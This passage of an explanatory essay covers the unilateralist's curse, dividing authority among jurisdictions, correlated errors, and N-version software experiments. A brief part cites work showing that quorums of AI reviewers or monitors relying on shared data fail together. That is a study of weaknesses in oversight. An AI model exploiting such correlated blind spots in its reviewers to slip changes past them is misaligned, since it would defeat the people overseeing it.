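| They pool their estimates and act on the average | 1.3% | 1.3% |

It doesn't much matter how the agents choose a single decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest agent decide, which removes the group's bias but offers no protection if that agent has poor judgment. Voting and pooling information work better because they use what every agent knows.

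Scientists and journals have practiced deference through agreements that lacked the force of law. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. In the early 2000s, after two published studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information.

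Deferring to the law works less well between countries. Even if every scientist obeys national rules, the country most optimistic about a dangerous technology will permit it, so the unilateralist's curse recurs among countries.

Agents who can't hold a vote can still imagine one, and act only if they expect a majority would agree. But it isn't obvious who should vote. Suppose only three companies can make a dangerous product. Other companies may have decided years ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means to make it, so a vote among the three would leave out those who were most worried. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a nation that wants a vote on geoengineering but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They think other nations may have good reason to exclude that nation from the vote.

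The principle of conformity serves the aims of the group that follows it, so it is good for the world only if those aims are good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas discuss a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss could destroy by walking out. The public is better off if the bosses don't defer to one another.

### When any one can block

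The model works in reverse when any one agent can block an initiative. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, and he stays in the underworld. Similarly, one signatory can block an international treaty that every signatory must ratify.

With five veto-holders who each follow their own estimate, an initiative worth +1 fails 58% of the time. This is the high rate of wrong refusals that comes with unanimity. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United States' veto in 2011 of a Security Council resolution condemning Israeli settlements. The United States defended it on the ground that the resolution would impede peace talks, which is a claim about the common good. Other members evidently disagreed. (Vetoes also serve national interests, so the model describes them only in part.)

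Veto-holders could correct for this by blocking only initiatives they estimate to be worth less than −1.13. Good initiatives would then fail 8% of the time. But an initiative worth −1 would pass 5% of the time instead of 0.01%, which removes most of the protection that unanimity offers. The correction makes sense when blocking a good initiative is as bad as passing a harmful one. If the initiative might kill millions of people, veto-holders should block it more readily than this threshold allows.

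### Has acting alone mostly done good?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses historical examples to argue against the principle of conformity. Its heroes include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Ignaz Semmelweis, who got doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of American missiles in 1983. The post adds that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, such as loyalty and fear of prison, and that the principle would slow progress further.

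Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2013. Their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they called "embarrassing for our argumentation". They replied that we may remember the successes better than the failures, or that the curse may have done good by offsetting an excessive respect for authority, in which case removing the curse alone could make things worse. They also suggested that humanity may have been lucky. Thousands of successful gambles on new ideas are weaker evidence for gambling than they seem if they all depended on whether science turns out to be beneficial, because they are then closer to one large bet.

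The heroes also fit the model less well than they seem to. Tubman and Schindler opposed people who didn't share their aims, so their disputes didn't come from honest errors of estimation. Petrov declined to pass on an alarm, which is closer to a veto. Semmelweis could try handwashing on his own ward, and if he had been wrong, the harm would have been small and easy to reverse. None of these cases shows that it is safe to let anyone who thinks it worthwhile take an irreversible step on behalf of the whole world.

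The post says that where the dangers are obvious, as with weapons technology, altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. One counterexample is The Progressive, an American magazine whose staff worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published it in the 1970s because they believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could make a bomb of unprecedented power, and at first resolved to tell nobody. He changed his mind after war broke out and, according to Bostrom and colleagues, started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

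A better objection is that society already controls most unilateral action. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should send it on for further testing, because the later stages are meant to catch such problems. Similarly, society may still gain from letting people start businesses even though most fail. On this view the curse matters most where no such safeguards exist, as Armstrong thinks is true of rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. His examples include research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, and future artificial intelligence, which he thought would belong to all three groups. He adds that rare disasters leave little data, so estimates of them vary widely. In the model, this variation is a larger standard deviation, which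 makes the curse worse.

### Separate domains and the same average loss

When jurisdictions have separate domains, dividing authority works like diversifying an investment. Sah compares a society with one ruler to a fortune with one investment manager. Splitting the fortune equally among several independent managers from the same pool leaves the average return unchanged but makes very good and very bad results rarer, because one manager's blunder affects only a share of the money. If each manager's return has variance σ², the overall return with n managers has variance σ²/n. With five managers, the standard deviation is 55% lower than with one.

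Sah's political examples are Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore, where concentrated power went well, and Idi Amin's Uganda, where it went very badly. He points out that most developing countries since the Second World War had highly centralised governments, and that most of them performed poorly. His basic model doesn't quite predict this, since greater volatility alone should produce successes as often as disasters.

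He also argues that if a society's capital falls below a certain threshold, it may be unable to recover for a long time, so one bad ruler can do damage that many good ones can't repair. In that case, lower volatility also improves the long-run average, because it makes falling below the threshold less likely.

Suppose one ruler has a 10% chance of ruining everything. Now suppose five independent rulers each govern a fifth, and each has a 10% chance of ruining their own part. The expected loss is 10% of the whole in both cases, but the chance of losing everything falls from 10% to 0.001%.

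Division also raises the chance of losing at least one part from 10% to 41%. Whether it helps overall depends on how much a society can lose and still recover. If the society collapses only when three of the five parts are lost, division cuts the risk of collapse from 10% to 0.86%. If losing two parts is enough, the risk is 8.1%, barely lower than under one ruler. If losing a single part brings down the rest, perhaps because that part grows all the food, the risk rises to 41%.

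Division also does harm if each ruler is more likely to fail than to succeed. If each of five parts has a 60% chance of ruin, a society that needs at least three surviving parts collapses 68% of the time, compared with 60% under one ruler.

Defenders of centralised rule have replied that people choose a ruler more carefully when more depends on the choice. Imperial China, for example, used elaborate examinations to select its officials. Sah answers that candidates learn to pass the test, and that nobody can foresee which abilities a society will need later. Even if careful selection halved the single ruler's chance of ruin to 5%, making the expected loss half that under five ordinary rulers, total loss would still be 5,000 times as likely as under the five.

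### When ruin spreads

All of this assumes that ruin stays where it starts. Suppose instead that each ruined domain has a probability s of taking all the others down with it. Everything is lost if at least one ruined domain spreads, or if all five fail by themselves. The second possibility is so unlikely that, unless s is tiny,

probability of total loss ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.1 × s)⁵.

| Chance that ruin spreads, s | Chance of total loss with five domains |
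|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 4.9% |
| 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 100% | 41% |

When s is above about 21%, five domains are more likely than one ruler to lose everything. When s is 100%, the risk is 41%, the same as under unilateral power.

Even when s is only 1%, total loss is about 500 times as likely as it would be with perfect containment. More division also isn't always safer. At that level of spread, the chance of total loss is 1.2% with two domains and 0.40% with three, but it rises to 0.41% with four and 0.50% with five. Each extra domain is another place that has to fail by itself before everything is lost, but also another place where a spreading disaster can begin. The second effect arises only when containment is imperfect, but it then soon outweighs the first. As a rough rule, n domains are safer than one only if s is below 1/n.

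The value of s depends on the hazard. A badly run pension system mostly hurts the country that runs it. An escaped virus may cross a border within a day, so a hundred countries that each license their own high-risk laboratories are closer to a hundred unilateral actors. The section on real proposals covers whether several AI projects are safer than one, which also depends partly on s.

### Ostrom's redundant institutions

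Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, made a well-known case for many local authorities. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999), she rejects the assumption that fishers and farmers cooperate only if a central government makes them, and she treats every policy as an experiment that may fail. If one agency sets the fishing rules for a whole coast and gets them wrong, it can ruin all the fisheries at once. If each fishery makes its own rules, some will fail, but a failure along the entire coast becomes much less likely.

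Ostrom limits the argument to fisheries that are relatively separable. If fish stay in one bay, s may be low. If they migrate along the coast, a single village that takes too many can leave its neighbours without fish. Overfishing can also spread if crews that have exhausted one fishing ground move on to the next. Under the rough rule, s has to be below about 10% on a coast with ten fisheries.

Political scientists call such arrangements polycentric. McGinnis lists their features as many centres of authority, overlapping responsibilities, and a shared system of law. The shared law has two opposite effects on the risk. A court that can stop one town from polluting another's river lowers s, but a bad national statute can make all the local authorities fail together because it applies to all of them.

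Lofthouse and Herzberg (2023), in *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, quote a warning that relying on one set of rules exposes everyone to "total institutional failure". They also quote Ostrom's view that action at several levels encourages experiments whose results people can compare.

Carbon dioxide from every country mixes in the same atmosphere, so no country can protect its own climate through good rules alone. Dividing authority still averages out mistakes, because warming depends on total emissions and one country's bad policy adds only its own share. It also lets countries copy policies that worked elsewhere. Cooling the planet with sulphates is different, because the country most eager to try it can act alone and change the climate for everyone. Dividing authority among independent governments could therefore be reasonable for testing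 carbon taxes but dangerous for geoengineering.

### Settlements beyond Earth

Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, among others, have argued that people should settle other planets so that no single disaster can kill everyone. This is the argument for separate domains on the largest scale. It works well for asteroids, since one that strikes Earth doesn't affect Mars. But the settlement has to be able to survive without Earth. If it depends on spare parts from Earth, a disaster there destroys both.

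Over long periods, several settlements are hardly safer than one unless the survivors can rebuild those that are lost. If five settlements each have a 10% chance of destruction per century and nobody resettles the dead ones, the chance that all five are gone after fifty centuries is 97%, compared with 99.5% for a single settlement. If the survivors replace every lost settlement before the next century begins, the chance of losing all five is 0.001% per century, or 0.05% over fifty centuries. Some butterfly species persist in this way. Storms and disease wipe out the population of one meadow after another, and butterflies from elsewhere recolonise them.

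Rebuilding needs traffic between settlements, but that traffic can spread the disaster. If each disaster that destroys a settlement has a 1% chance of destroying all the others, the risk over fifty centuries rises from 0.05% to 22%. Ships that bring new settlers can also bring an infection, although a voyage of several months would act as a quarantine for fast-moving diseases. Distance would help much less against an enemy, human or artificial, that meant to reach every settlement, and not at all against the explosion of a nearby star.

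Jurisdictions can be separated on Earth as well as in space, and the right kind of separation depends on the hazard. An island that can close its borders and feed itself may survive a pandemic, but it would need food that doesn't depend on sunlight to survive the dark years after a very large volcanic eruption.

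## What would independence between jurisdictions require?

Jurisdictions that never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because some proposals are harder to judge than others. If one jurisdiction misses the danger in a proposal, that proposal is probably hard to judge, so the others are more likely to miss the danger too. Their errors would be independent only if every proposal were equally hard to judge, or if how hard one jurisdiction finds a proposal were unrelated to how hard the others find it.

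Engineers ran into this problem when they had several teams write the same safety-critical program and the teams made similar mistakes. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, suggest that this happens because the problem the teams are all solving is inherently difficult. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of flight software, where landing in severe wind shear is harder to program correctly than level flight in calm air, whoever writes the program.

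### Errors that are independent case by case

Suppose that half of all harmful proposals are easy to recognise and half are hard. A jurisdiction wrongly approves 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, so its average error rate is 10%. Two such jurisdictions have no contact, and their errors on any given proposal are independent. Both err on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the easy proposals and 0.18 × 0.18 = 3.24% of the hard ones. Over all harmful proposals, both err 1.64% of the time, rather than the 1% found by multiplying their average error rates.

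The extra 0.64% is the covariance of the two errors, meaning the probability that both err minus the product of their separate probabilities. It is zero when the errors are independent. In general it has two parts:

covariance of the errors = average covariance within each circumstance + covariance of the two error rates across circumstances.

The covariance within each circumstance comes from links such as one jurisdiction copying another, and in this example it is zero. The other part comes from error rates that rise and fall together, and keeping the jurisdictions apart does not reduce it. Here both rates are 8 percentage points above average on hard proposals and 8 below on easy ones, so this part is 0.08², or 0.64%.

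He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, apply the decomposition to groups of AI reviewers that must approve changes to a computer system. If all the reviewers rely on the same out-of-date monitoring data, they become more likely to err together, even if different developers built them. (He and Yu's structural cut, a count of the faults it would take to authorise a bad change, comes up in the section on judging real proposals.)

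Hughes had used similar reasoning for hardware in 1987. Littlewood illustrates it with an emergency cooling system that has two pumps, either of which is enough. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, perhaps because of poor maintenance, so the other is more likely to fail too. Suppose each pump fails one time in ten. If every pump fails in a tenth of environments and none fails in the rest, both pumps fail together 10% of the time, so the second pump adds no protection. If every environment is equally stressful, they fail together 1% of the time. Real pumps fall between these two cases.

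### Eckhardt and Lee on separately written programs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently, even if the teams have no influence on one another. Builders of redundant software used to assume that separate development was enough to make failures independent.

Their model starts from the population of programs that programmers might write for a task. A project picks two of them at random. The difficulty of an input is the share of the population that fails on it, so if 30% of the programs would fail on some input, each of the two has a 30% chance of failing on it, and both fail with probability 0.3². Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives

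probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty.

The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that ever arises is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought it unreasonable to expect this in most applications.

The variance can be much larger than the other term. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through an example with five possible inputs. One of them arises 99% of the time, and every program handles it correctly. The other four are rare, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each. A program fails 0.58% of the time on average, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time, 110 times as often. If one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too.

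Each program in that example is more than 99% reliable, so a low error rate is no evidence of independence. It may even be a sign that regulators' errors coincide. If a regulator rarely errs because most of its cases are easy, its few errors will fall on the hard cases, and another competent regulator's errors will tend to fall on the same ones.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how often a majority vote among several programs fails. In one hypothetical population, the average program fails twice in 10,000 uses, and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. A vote among five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would cut it more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

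If more than half of the programs in a population fail on some inputs, adding voters makes failure on those inputs more likely, because the majority is usually wrong about them. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, the overall failure rate is lowest with seven programs and rises if more are added. As the number of voters grows very large, this rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of the population fails, plus half the share on which exactly half fails.

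These figures are all averages over the programs a project might have picked. Two particular programs may never fail on the same input, but nobody can infer this from the fact that separate teams wrote them.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from one population and so find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use different methods, such as different programming languages and testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficult inputs, and

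probability that both fail = (average difficulty for method A × average difficulty for method B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

Separate jurisdictions can do better than independence if each is especially good at judging the cases the other tends to get wrong, because the covariance between their error rates is then negative. Suppose that half of harmful proposals are chemical and half are biological. Agency A wrongly approves 18% of the chemical ones and 2% of the biological ones, and agency B does the reverse. Each agency errs on 10% of the proposals overall, but both err on only 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.36% of them. Both would err on 1% if their errors were independent, and on 1.64% if both had A's strengths.

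Mixing methods is also a reasonable choice when nobody knows which cases each method finds hard. The product of two numbers is never greater than the average of their squares, so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. (It can still be worse than a pair that both use the better method.)

It is much harder to show that the covariance is negative in a real case. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, estimating the difficulty of even one input would require running many independently written programs on it. A government can't set up a hundred food-safety agencies to find out which applications most of them would get wrong, but it can look at where the difficulty probably comes from. If two agencies employ different specialists but both depend on animal tests, both will struggle with a substance that harms people but not mice.

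### A shared flaw among five jurisdictions

In the running example, each of five jurisdictions wrongly approves 10% of harmful proposals. Suppose that one harmful proposal in twenty comes with a shared flaw, such as a false safety report that all five jurisdictions read, and that each jurisdiction has a 90% chance of approving a proposal with this flaw. To keep the average error rate at 10%, each must wrongly approve 5.8% of the harmful proposals without the flaw.

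| Approvals needed | Harmful proposals that go ahead, independent errors | Harmful proposals that go ahead, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One of five (unilateral power) | 41% | 29% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| Four of five | 0.046% | 4.6% |
| Five of five (unanimity) | 0.001% | 3.0% |

Under unanimity, wrong acts become nearly 3,000 times as common. Almost all of that risk comes from the flaw, which contributes 0.05 × 0.9⁵, or 2.95%. The jurisdictions' ordinary errors contribute less than 0.0001%.

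The shared flaw also makes additional consents much less effective. When errors were independent, each added consent divided the risk by ten. With the shared flaw, a second consent lowers the risk from 10% to 4.4%, a third to 3.7%, a fourth to 3.3% and a fifth to 3.0%. Reducing the risk to 0.001%, the level reached with five independent consents, would require 81 jurisdictions to agree unanimously. If each correctly approves a needed proposal 90% of the time, independently of the rest, all 81 would approve only about one needed proposal in 5,000.

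The flaw also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that a proposal is needed. With independent errors, five approvals are 59,049 times as likely for a needed proposal as for a harmful one. With the flaw, they are only 20 times as likely, assuming that wrong refusals are still independent. Each voter approves a harmful proposal that has a false safety report with probability 90%, the same as for a needed proposal, so nobody can tell the two apart by counting votes. Since one harmful proposal in twenty has such a report, the ratio can't exceed 20 to 1, however many voters there are.

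A shared flaw can change which rule is best. If harmful and needed proposals are equally common and a wrong act does 100 times the harm of a wrong refusal, the best rule for independent jurisdictions is to require approval from four of the five. With the shared flaw, banning all the proposals causes less expected loss than any vote among the five, because even unanimous approval isn't strong enough evidence to justify going ahead. A 5% chance of a false report is enough to cause this change, even though the jurisdictions' individual error rates stay the same.

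### Why the risk falls under unilateral power

Under unilateral power, the same flaw makes a harmful act less likely, at 29% instead of 41%. Five jurisdictions with 10% error rates average half an error per harmful proposal, whether or not their errors are correlated, but the shared flaw concentrates those errors on fewer proposals. A harmful proposal that receives any approval receives 1.2 on average when errors are independent and 1.7 with the flaw. Coinciding errors are better when one approval is enough to cause the harm, because further approvals add nothing to it, but worse when all five are needed, because the harm then occurs only if all five jurisdictions err on the same proposal.

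Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, states the general result, which concerns associated events. Errors are associated if any two measures that never fall when another jurisdiction errs have a covariance of zero or more. If the errors are associated, then

probability that at least one errs ≤ the figure for independent errors,

probability that all err ≥ the figure for independent errors.

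Li applies this to AI systems that detect attacks on a computer network in two steps, where an error in either step spoils the result. If each step fails 5% of the time and the failures have a correlation of about 0.3, the chance that at least one step fails falls from 9.75% under independence to 8.3%, while the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.7%. The same correlation would therefore make a system more reliable if it needs both steps to work, but less reliable if the second step is a backup for the first.

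Association is a stronger condition than positive correlation between every pair. Li constructs two cases, each with three events that each happen half the time. In both cases, any two events coincide 27% of the time, slightly more than the 25% for independent events. In one case, at least one event happens 96% of the time, compared with 87.5% under independence. In the other, all three coincide only 4% of the time, compared with 12.5% under independence. Positive pairwise correlations are therefore not enough to apply the theorem. The theorem does cover the shared flaw, because errors are always associated when their only dependence comes from a single circumstance that raises or lowers every jurisdiction's error rate together.

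The reversal applies to wrong refusals too. Suppose a false alarm makes all five jurisdictions likely to refuse a needed proposal, with the same probabilities as before. Under unanimity, wrong refusals fall from 41% to 29%, because the jurisdictions tend to veto the same proposals by mistake.

It also means that using different methods can increase the risk when any one jurisdiction can act alone. With the chemical and biological agencies above, at least one errs on 19.6% of harmful proposals, compared with 18.4% for two agencies with the same strengths. If five jurisdictions' errors never coincided, at least one would approve a harmful proposal 50% of the time. Still, this is a poor reason to encourage jurisdictions to make the same mistakes when each can cause a catastrophe alone. Even in the shared-flaw example, letting any jurisdiction act alone is about ten times as dangerous as requiring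 unanimity and three times as dangerous as leaving the decision to one jurisdiction.

### An unknown error rate

Uncertainty about the jurisdictions' common error rate has the same effect as correlation. Suppose there is no false report and the five jurisdictions err independently, but they all use the same untested assessment method. There is a 5% chance that the method gives each of them a 90% error rate on harmful proposals, and otherwise the rate is 5.8%. The calculation for the next harmful proposal is the same as before, so the chance that all five wrongly approve it is again 3.0%.

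Milder uncertainty about the error rate also matters. If the common error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the best estimate is 10%, and raising 10% to the fifth power gives 0.001%. The correct figure is the average of 0.01⁵ and 0.19⁵, which is 0.012%, twelve times as much. An analyst who puts a best estimate into pⁿ therefore understates the risk unless the error rate is known for certain, even if the errors are independent.

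Over many decisions, a fixed but unknown error rate has different effects from a flaw that comes and goes. If each of 1,000 harmful proposals has its own 5% chance of a false report, a unanimity rule is almost certain to let at least one through. If there is instead a single 5% chance that the method is worthless, the chance of letting any through is only about 5%, but in the bad case hundreds get through. Testing also helps more when the error rate is fixed. In a test on ten proposals already known to be harmful, a jurisdiction with a worthless method would approve about nine, while one with a sound method would usually approve none or one. The same test could miss a flaw that comes and goes, because the ten proposals might easily include no false report.

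### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often use a simpler model of dependence with a single number, beta, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause striking all the copies at once. If a component fails with probability p, the common cause strikes with probability βp. Each component also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p. For n copies, approximately,

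probability that all fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

If p is 1% and beta is 10%, two components fail together with probability 0.1% + (0.9%)², or 0.108%, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. A third copy lowers the risk to 0.10007%, and further copies can't lower it below 0.1%. In the running example, where p is 10%, the same beta makes the risk of a unanimous wrong act at least 1%, a thousand times what it would be under independence.

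Littlewood reports beta factors from 7% to 40% for hardware, though he describes the data as scanty. The shared flaw in the running example accounts for 45% of each jurisdiction's errors, which is severe, but only slightly above that range. He also cites a calculation for a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 uses. Each component could fail up to 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only about 0.5% of the time with realistic common causes.

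The model assumes that beta stays the same when the components improve, which Littlewood doubts. Suppose that better training halves each component's failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%. If beta stays at 10%, the risk that two components fail together also roughly halves, from 0.108% to 0.052%. But training may remove only the mistakes peculiar to one component and leave the common cause just as likely. Beta then rises to 20%, and the joint risk falls only to 0.102%. Littlewood found little hard evidence about which case is more realistic. For jurisdictions, the second seems quite plausible, since a course that teaches inspectors to read reports more carefully won't help them if the report is a skilful forgery.

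### Condorcet's jury and its evidence

The best-known argument that large groups judge well is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each juror has the same chance of voting correctly, that this chance is above one half, and that the votes are independent given the truth. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time in a jury of 101 and about 99.9% of the time in a jury of 1,001. If jurors are right less than half the time, a larger jury makes the majority more likely to be wrong. At 45%, the majority in a jury of 1,001 is almost always wrong.

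Independence "given the truth" means that once we know whether the defendant is guilty, one juror's vote tells us nothing more about another's. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, argue that this is false of real juries. Jurors don't observe the crime itself but all observe the same testimony and exhibits, so if a witness has lied convincingly, most of them will vote the wrong way.

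In Dietrich and List's model, jurors' votes are independent only given the evidence. They assume each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, and they call the evidence misleading if the ideal observer would draw the wrong conclusion from it. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence is misleading in one case in twenty, adding jurors can't raise the majority's chance above 95%. Dietrich and List also show that if the standard of proof is stricter than the evidence can support, there may be no jury large enough to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

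The three-of-five rule in the shared-flaw example behaves similarly. It errs on 5.1% of harmful proposals, and with more jurisdictions the error rate of a simple majority would approach 5%, the frequency of the false report. In both cases the evidence limits accuracy, so gathering more evidence would help more than adding jurors or jurisdictions.

The risk falls if two of the five jurisdictions use one safety report and the other three use a separately prepared one, with unanimity and the 10% error rates unchanged. Each report has its own independent 5% chance of being false. The first two jurisdictions both approve a harmful proposal 4.4% of the time and the other three all approve it 3.7% of the time, so all five approve 0.16% of harmful proposals, about an eighteenth of the risk with one shared report. In this example, a second investigation reduces the risk more than adding 25 jurisdictions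 that read the first report would. But much of the gain disappears if both investigators buy their data from the same laboratory.

### A case where multiplication is justified

Multiplying probabilities is sometimes valid even when two safeguards face the same difficult cases. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a safety system with two channels, either of which can bring a plant to a safe state. Channel A is complicated and probably contains faults, so engineers can claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults and never fail.

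Let p be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen occasion, and q the probability that B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when it was built and doesn't vary between occasions. If we already know p, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A will fail today. The probability that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore exactly p × q. This is an upper limit on the system's failure rate, since an imperfect B might still work when A fails. If A fails once in 1,000 occasions and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that the system fails on a given occasion is at most 1 in 100,000.

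Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns two channels that both sometimes fail, and whose failures tend to cluster on the same difficult inputs. It doesn't undermine this argument, because a perfect channel has no failures to cluster. Engineers therefore have to estimate the chance that B has any faults. That estimate is harder to support than a claim that B has a low failure rate, but it is more useful here.

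The product is valid only if p and q are known, and in practice an assessor is unsure of both. A reason to doubt one channel may also be a reason to doubt the other, as when both teams worked from the same misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add to the product a probability C that something has spoiled both channels. If C is 1 in 10,000, the bound in the example rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. The bound then has a floor, as in the beta-factor model, and further testing of A won't lower that floor.

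The argument applies to a dangerous act only if the act requires joint consent, so that B can stop it alone. It doesn't apply to wrong refusals, because a false alarm from either channel is enough to stop something needed. B must also be a safeguard that could be perfect. A mechanical interlock that keeps a door shut while radiation is above a fixed level might qualify, because engineers can examine everything it does. A regulator that judges open-ended proposals will almost certainly make a mistake eventually, so its q is close to 1 and p × q is hardly lower than p alone.

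## How independent have separate designers, operators and regulators proved to be?

Separate designers and operators have failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, adding a second designer or operator has often cut failures to a tenth or less, except where both relied on the same organisation or the same piece of information. The best measurements come from software, because researchers can run several people's programs on the same million cases, which they can't do with regulators.

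### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program, which read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the task, though they could consult any books. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

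Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their output with that of a trusted 28th program. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more would have failed together on less than one case, but they did so on 704, including two cases where eight programs failed.

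The published counts also give the failure rate for an average pair or trio of programs.

| Failures per million cases | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs both fail | 0.36 | 13 |
| At least two of three fail | 1.1 | 37 |
| All three fail | 0.0002 | 1.1 |

If a disaster requires both programs to fail, the second program makes it 54 times rarer. If the programs failed independently, it would be about 1,900 times rarer. Requiring a third program to fail as well makes the disaster another 12 times rarer. In the beta-factor model, the third program would add almost nothing, but it helped here because no case caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail.

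These figures don't measure how often two programs would both have launched a missile by mistake. Each program produced 241 results per case, nearly all of them intermediate steps, and an error in any one counted as a failure.

### Why the programs failed together

Copying and shared teaching probably don't explain the common faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, because all of them involved programs from both universities, which are on opposite sides of the country. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification either, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were very similar.

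One of these parts was deciding whether three radar points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. One program failed 231 times for this reason. Another failed 37 times for the same reason, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

Programs that share a mistake can still fail on different cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but only eight cases made more than one of them fail.

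*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined how many programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the code. Two different faults produce a joint failure if the same unusual input triggers both. Looking for weaknesses that two agencies' methods share can therefore miss some of their joint errors.

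About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that this may be because ordinary testing catches one programmer's slips more easily than misconceptions that several programmers share. If so, testing improves each program but raises the share of its remaining failures that other programs also have. This is the less favourable of the two possibilities Littlewood considered for the beta factor. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also had several faults in common with the others, so experience did not prevent shared faults.

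### The dispute and the later experiments

The experiment annoyed the developers of the technique, which is called N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students said that students had written the programs without a proper development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on 0.07% of cases, while those in one UCLA experiment had failed on 27%, though they conceded that UCLA might have picked unusually hard cases. They also pointed out that the UCLA group had never tested for independence. It had counted identical faults, which is different, as the cosine example shows. One UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and told the programmers which algorithms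 to use, leaving them less room to differ.

Knight and Leveson were right on the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes a larger experiment, sponsored by NASA, in which sixty programmers at four universities wrote twenty versions of an aerospace program. According to Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics, the failures again weren't independent. The researchers included both Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly. A single NASA program failed on 0.6% of cases and a group of three on 0.02%, a thirtyfold improvement, compared with about nineteenfold in Knight and Leveson's data.

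The process does seem to matter, as the critics argued. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), repeated the NASA task with 34 student teams in Hong Kong, using a corrected specification. Thirty of the 34 programs handled 100,000 cases without a failure. The other four produced 57 joint failures, slightly fewer than the roughly 63 expected if the programs failed independently.

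That total is consistent with independence, but the pairs differed widely. One pair failed together 25 times, three times as often as predicted. Another never failed together, although 17 joint failures were predicted. The average doesn't support a general conclusion, because only four programs were faulty and one of them was very badly written.

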